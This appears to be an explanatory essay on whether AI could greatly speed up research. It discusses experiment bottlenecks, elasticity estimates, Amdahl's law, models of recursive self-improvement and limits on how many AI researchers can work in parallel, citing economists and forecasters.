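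Trammell expects AI teams eventually to become more varied than human ones, because developers can change an artificial network much more easily than a brain, but this has not happened yet. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, notes that specialisation among today's AI agents is often superficial. Developers may give the same general model different instructions, and such groups gain mostly from working in parallel.

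Counting copies also leaves out differences in quality. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the standard equation allows enough weak researchers to replace any strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. If Tadepalli is right, a forecast that equates a model's copies with a certain number of human researchers could be badly wrong for problems that none of the copies can solve.

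### Experiments and computing power

MacAskill and Moorhouse also account for researchers' need for experiments. Labour makes up about 70 percent of American R&D spending, so they give thinking a weight of 0.7 and physical inputs such as equipment a weight of 0.3. If physical inputs do not grow, a century of progress in a decade requires about 7,000 times as much thinking, rather than 620 times. They round this up to 10,000, which is still far below ten million.

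This calculation assumes that thinking can replace experiments fairly easily. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to experiments, and research teams respond by using 2 percent more experiments per researcher, the elasticity is 2. MacAskill and Moorhouse set it at 1 in their version.

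To see how much depends on this number, suppose that labour L and experiments E both start at 1 and have equal weights:

research effort = (½ × L^r + ½ × E^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The table shows how much research effort rises if labour grows and the number of experiments stays fixed. If λ is 1, progress initially speeds up by the same factor.

| Elasticity of substitution | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour |
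|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

Even unlimited labour can only double research effort at an elasticity of 0.5, because experiments become the bottleneck. This limit disappears at an elasticity of 2, because researchers can make up for missing experiments by thinking harder.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers in AI research. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee, which gives an estimate of 2.58.

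But AI models also grew, so a test on a full-sized model needed more computing power every year. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the estimate using the number of near-full-sized experiments a company could run, and got an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

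The data are too poor to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for the computing power used in experiments, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption effectively holds the number of full-sized experiments constant, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Their staff numbers also include people who do no research.

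The difference between the two estimates is crucial to whether AI could keep speeding up its own improvement on a fixed stock of computers. It could do so if the elasticity is above 1 and λ is larger than β. If the elasticity is below 1, it could do so only if ideas became easier to find as technology advanced, which Whitfill and Wu think implausible.

People who run such experiments expect them to be a serious limit. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee and that every copy thought 30 times as fast, giving the company 900 times the labour while computing power for experiments grew at its usual rate.

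Most of the five named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. They thought AI progress would be about 2 to 20 times faster overall. One expected ten years of progress to take four or five years, and another expected sixty years of progress to take three. One expected the speed-up to shrink over time, with three years of progress taking less than four months but ten years still taking three or four years. Two others expected the speed-up to increase.

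With a λ of 0.75 and no other limits, 900 times the labour would at first make progress 164 times as fast. Even the most optimistic interviewee gave a far lower figure. The figures are only roughly comparable, because the interviewees were estimating progress over several years, during which ideas would become harder to find.

Much of the disagreement was about how far better thinking could improve experiments. One researcher thought eliminating all bugs would speed up the experimental part of a project by 5 percent, while two others thought the speedup could be as much as fivefold. AI could also run many more small experiments, since most of the time they take is spent on programming. But some methods work only on large models. Training from human feedback, for example, may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it works well on GPT-3 and GPT-4.

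Five people are a very small sample, and the interviewers found them through their own professional contacts. The interviewers consider this group most representative of researchers who expect fairly rapid progress, so a broader group might have given lower estimates. The interviews also took place before AI agents could do much research, so the answers might be different today.

### Steps that cannot be sped up

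Suppose a project takes ten months, and one of those months is a waiting period that no amount of thinking can shorten. If AI does the other nine months' work 100 times as fast, the project takes 1.09 months, which is about nine times as fast as before. If AI does that work instantly, the project still takes a month. When a tenth of the work cannot be sped up, the whole can become at most ten times as fast. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law:

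speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

Here s is the share of the work that cannot be sped up, and N is how many times faster the rest becomes.

In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) treats human judgment as a bottleneck. In any large project, some decisions depend on what people want, which an AI agent cannot guess. Better agents reduce the human effort a project takes, but doubling the project's size still doubles that effort. This follows mainly from Liang's assumption that a fixed share of decisions is new to the agent. If an agent learned people's wishes during the project, human effort could grow more slowly than project size.

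Amdahl's law also applies only to a single project. A drug company cannot shorten a five-year trial by thinking harder, but with enough money and patients it can run many trials at once. More drugs would then arrive each year, even though each would take as long as before.

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines. The effect of AI depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how well it does them and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. His main example assumes strong bottlenecks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. An earlier study he co-wrote estimated bottlenecks in hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a similar value in the typical field, but it compared the contributions of different people, not of people and machines.

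Equipment and other non-labour costs account for about a third of research spending. If machines became infinitely good at everything they already do, research would become only 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do half of those tasks, and the rest still needed equipment such as telescopes and centrifuges, research would become 1.44 times as fast.

AI would make a much larger difference by taking over tasks that people do now. The table gives the speed-up in Benjamin Jones's model if machines are infinitely productive at every task they perform.

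| Share of human research tasks AI takes over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |

To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to take over at least slightly more than half of human research tasks, however intelligent it was. If AI took on 80 percent of those tasks, machines would need to be only about ten times as productive as they are today to achieve the same speedup.

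Benjamin Jones's laboratory spends the money it saves on more people and ends up with fifteen times as many on each remaining task. This is why the figure of 225 does not contradict Amdahl's law, even though a tenth of the human tasks remain. Adding people would speed up building instruments, but it would not shorten a waiting period. The figures in the table are too high for research with many such steps.

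As evidence of strong bottlenecks, Benjamin Jones notes that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse could reply that computers took over one narrow task, whereas they expect AI to do almost all the thinking in research. Under Jones's model, too, such an AI would enormously speed up pure mathematics and software design. The disagreement is therefore mainly about fields such as drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large part of the work.

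### AI that improves AI

AI research differs from other fields because its results increase the supply of researchers. Better algorithms allow the same computers to run more AI researchers, who can then find still better algorithms. This loop speeds up by itself only if each round of progress adds more research effort than the next round requires.

Tadepalli distinguishes AI's capability, the share of AI research tasks it can do, from its efficiency, the amount of research it produces with a given amount of computing power. Improving efficiency alone would leave the tasks that only people can do as a bottleneck, while improving capability alone would spread the same computing power over more tasks. Acceleration lasts only if doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles both the supply of AI labour and the amount of research that human bottlenecks allow.

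Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of research effort doubles the limit set by human tasks 3.45 times. This estimate comes mostly from the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, which has doubled every four to seven months. The same increase in effort doubles the supply of AI labour only 1.07 times, with a plausible range from 0.45 to 2.52.

Lasting acceleration occurred in 49 percent of simulations that allow for these uncertainties. It never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but it did in 85 percent of those with the fastest. The model includes the computing power needed to run AI researchers but not the computing power needed for their experiments, so 49 percent is too high if experiments are a serious bottleneck.

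In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the feedback loop between AI's abilities and AI research is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. For the loop to sustain itself, a one-point gain on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the productivity gain per point has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising.

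By this estimate, AI progress could not yet keep accelerating without more people or computing power. The estimate is rough, because engineers may misjudge how much time AI saves them, and writing code twice as fast does not double the rate of discovery. Progress could still be fast, since companies continue to buy more computers.

### How many researchers can work at once

Trammell argues that these models leave out a further limit by assuming that technology can advance at any speed if enough researchers work on it. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

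Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let many researchers divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. For example, an accurate simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at once. At any given time, this technology limits how many researchers can contribute usefully. Adding researchers beyond that limit achieves nothing, so λ effectively falls to zero.

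In AI research, adding researchers can speed up progress only so much, partly because some calculations must wait for the results of earlier ones. More computers can run more experiments at once, but only faster computers or better methods can shorten each experiment. The rest of the limit comes from coordination, because a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating one another's work and learn from one another's results.

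Once AI has automated research, Trammell distinguishes three possible cases:

- The ceiling rises at least as fast as the supply of researchers. The standard models then hold, and research can accelerate explosively if ideas do not become harder to find too quickly.
- The ceiling rises faster than the technology itself but more slowly than the supply of researchers. An explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
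- The ceiling rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

Trammell thinks the ceiling seldom mattered in the past, because researchers were scarce. If so, there is little historical evidence about how high it is. MIT's wartime Radiation Laboratory coordinated nearly 4,000 people, but AI companies may soon have millions of AI researchers.

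Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently. The experimenters would measure how far each group got in a fixed time and at what group size additional agents began to duplicate work. They could then repeat the test with better coordination tools to see how much that limit rose.

Such an experiment could separate λ from β, as national statistics cannot, because every group would start from the same level of technology. The results might not apply to research in which progress is hard to measure. Agents can easily measure whether a model trains faster, but would find it harder to agree on which of a thousand new theories deserved more work.

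### Could AI slow science?

In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that science suffers from a shortage of research labour. The number of papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while by most measures progress stayed constant or slowed. Like Chu and Evans, they attribute this partly to scientists having too many papers to read, but also to universities rewarding them for writing more. If so, AI would make matters worse by producing more papers, like adding lanes to a motorway where the delay is at a toll booth.

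They also expect AI to cause problems unrelated to the number of papers. Machine learning had already led to errors in over 600 papers across 30 fields before language models came into wide use. More than 400 papers on diagnosing Covid-19 with AI produced no clinically useful tool.

AI could also prolong the use of a wrong theory by making good predictions from it. Astronomers once predicted the planets' motions accurately with a model that put the Earth at the centre, by adding more and more small circles to the orbits. Making those predictions more accurate would not have led them to put the Sun at the centre.

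A field can suffer if someone solves its problems without helping others understand the solutions. The mathematician William Thurston proved the main theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, in papers that others found hard to follow. Students soon avoided the subject, although many interesting questions remained. An AI that proves theorems quickly could have this effect on many fields at once.

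The doubling of submissions to STOC fits the warning about too many papers. The unit distance result is more encouraging, since mathematicians quickly understood the AI's proof and improved on it. But that was one famous problem, and few results will get that much attention if AI produces thousands of them.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a user had reposted the essay, objected that it describes AI like the models of 2025, while the optimistic forecasts are about much more capable systems. This is a fair response to the point about errors, since better models may make fewer mistakes and can help find mistakes made by others. It is less convincing on limited attention, because better models would give people even more to read.

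Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that science is running out of easy discoveries, because new fields keep opening up. If poor incentives and overloaded readers explain most of the slowdown, β is lower than economists estimate. AI could then speed up science a great deal once universities and journals deal with those problems.

### Which past limits would remain

Genewein and colleagues argue that the growing difficulty of research may be only a minor obstacle for AI. Sustaining Moore's law has required an 18-fold increase in researchers since the early 1970s, but an AI company could run 18 times as many AI researchers within hours by reassigning computers from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. If chips and software keep improving and investment keeps growing at recent rates, it could run that many at little extra cost after slightly more than a year.

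This is a strong argument about difficulty. If the past pattern for chips continued, another 18-fold increase would be enough for about twenty more doublings in density. But Genewein and colleagues apply the argument only to the thinking involved in research. They acknowledge that AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments and that nobody can speed up chip manufacturing at will.

The long training that human researchers need would matter much less with AI, since new copies of a trained model need no further training. Trammell notes that the copies can also share code and experiment records directly.

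Copies of a single model would not decline in ability as more were added, but a company with a fixed number of computers can run more AI researchers if it uses smaller, weaker models. If Tadepalli is right that many weak researchers cannot replace a strong one, such an expansion could also yield less progress than expected from the number of researchers added.

Secrecy would still be a problem between companies, though not among AI copies working for the same one. Competing AI companies could duplicate one another's research, as isolated Soviet institutes did. Trammell adds that AI researchers, unlike human ones, would presumably not leave to start a rival company. Trammell expects this to help development, but it would also remove one way that methods spread.

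The need for experiments is the limit on AI-driven research most likely to remain. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on designing the most useful experiments. They also suggest that robots could later run more experiments. One of Forethought's interviewees thought the best use of abundant AI labour might be to design laboratories that deliver results faster.

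Thinking can probably replace equipment much more in some fields than in others, and a single elasticity of substitution for all research would hide this. In Soviet physics, mathematical skill partly made up for missing computers but not for poor vacuum equipment.

Review would still limit progress wherever people cannot check results automatically. No tool comparable to a proof checker exists for determining whether a new drug is safe or a theory is worth pursuing. Genewein and colleagues warn that AI self-improvement could stall or even reverse without tests that can measure superhuman abilities.

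Forecasters disagree most about adoption. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so a century of progress in a decade is possible even if medicine and particle physics do not advance at all. Benjamin Jones argues that the slowest parts of the economy matter most. When an industry becomes much more productive, its products get cheaper and its share of the economy shrinks, so further gains there count for less. Farming, for example, has become hugely more productive while shrinking to less than 1 percent of American GDP.

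Both views can be correct, because MacAskill and Moorhouse mean new technology in a broad sense and acknowledge in a footnote that the average speed of technological progress does not translate directly into TFP growth. AI might therefore produce a century's worth of inventions in a decade while productivity grew much less. Even a modest rise in productivity growth would have large effects if it lasted. Benjamin Jones calculates that living standards would rise about 15-fold in 150 years with growth of 1.8 percent a year, and about 50-fold with growth of 2.6 percent.
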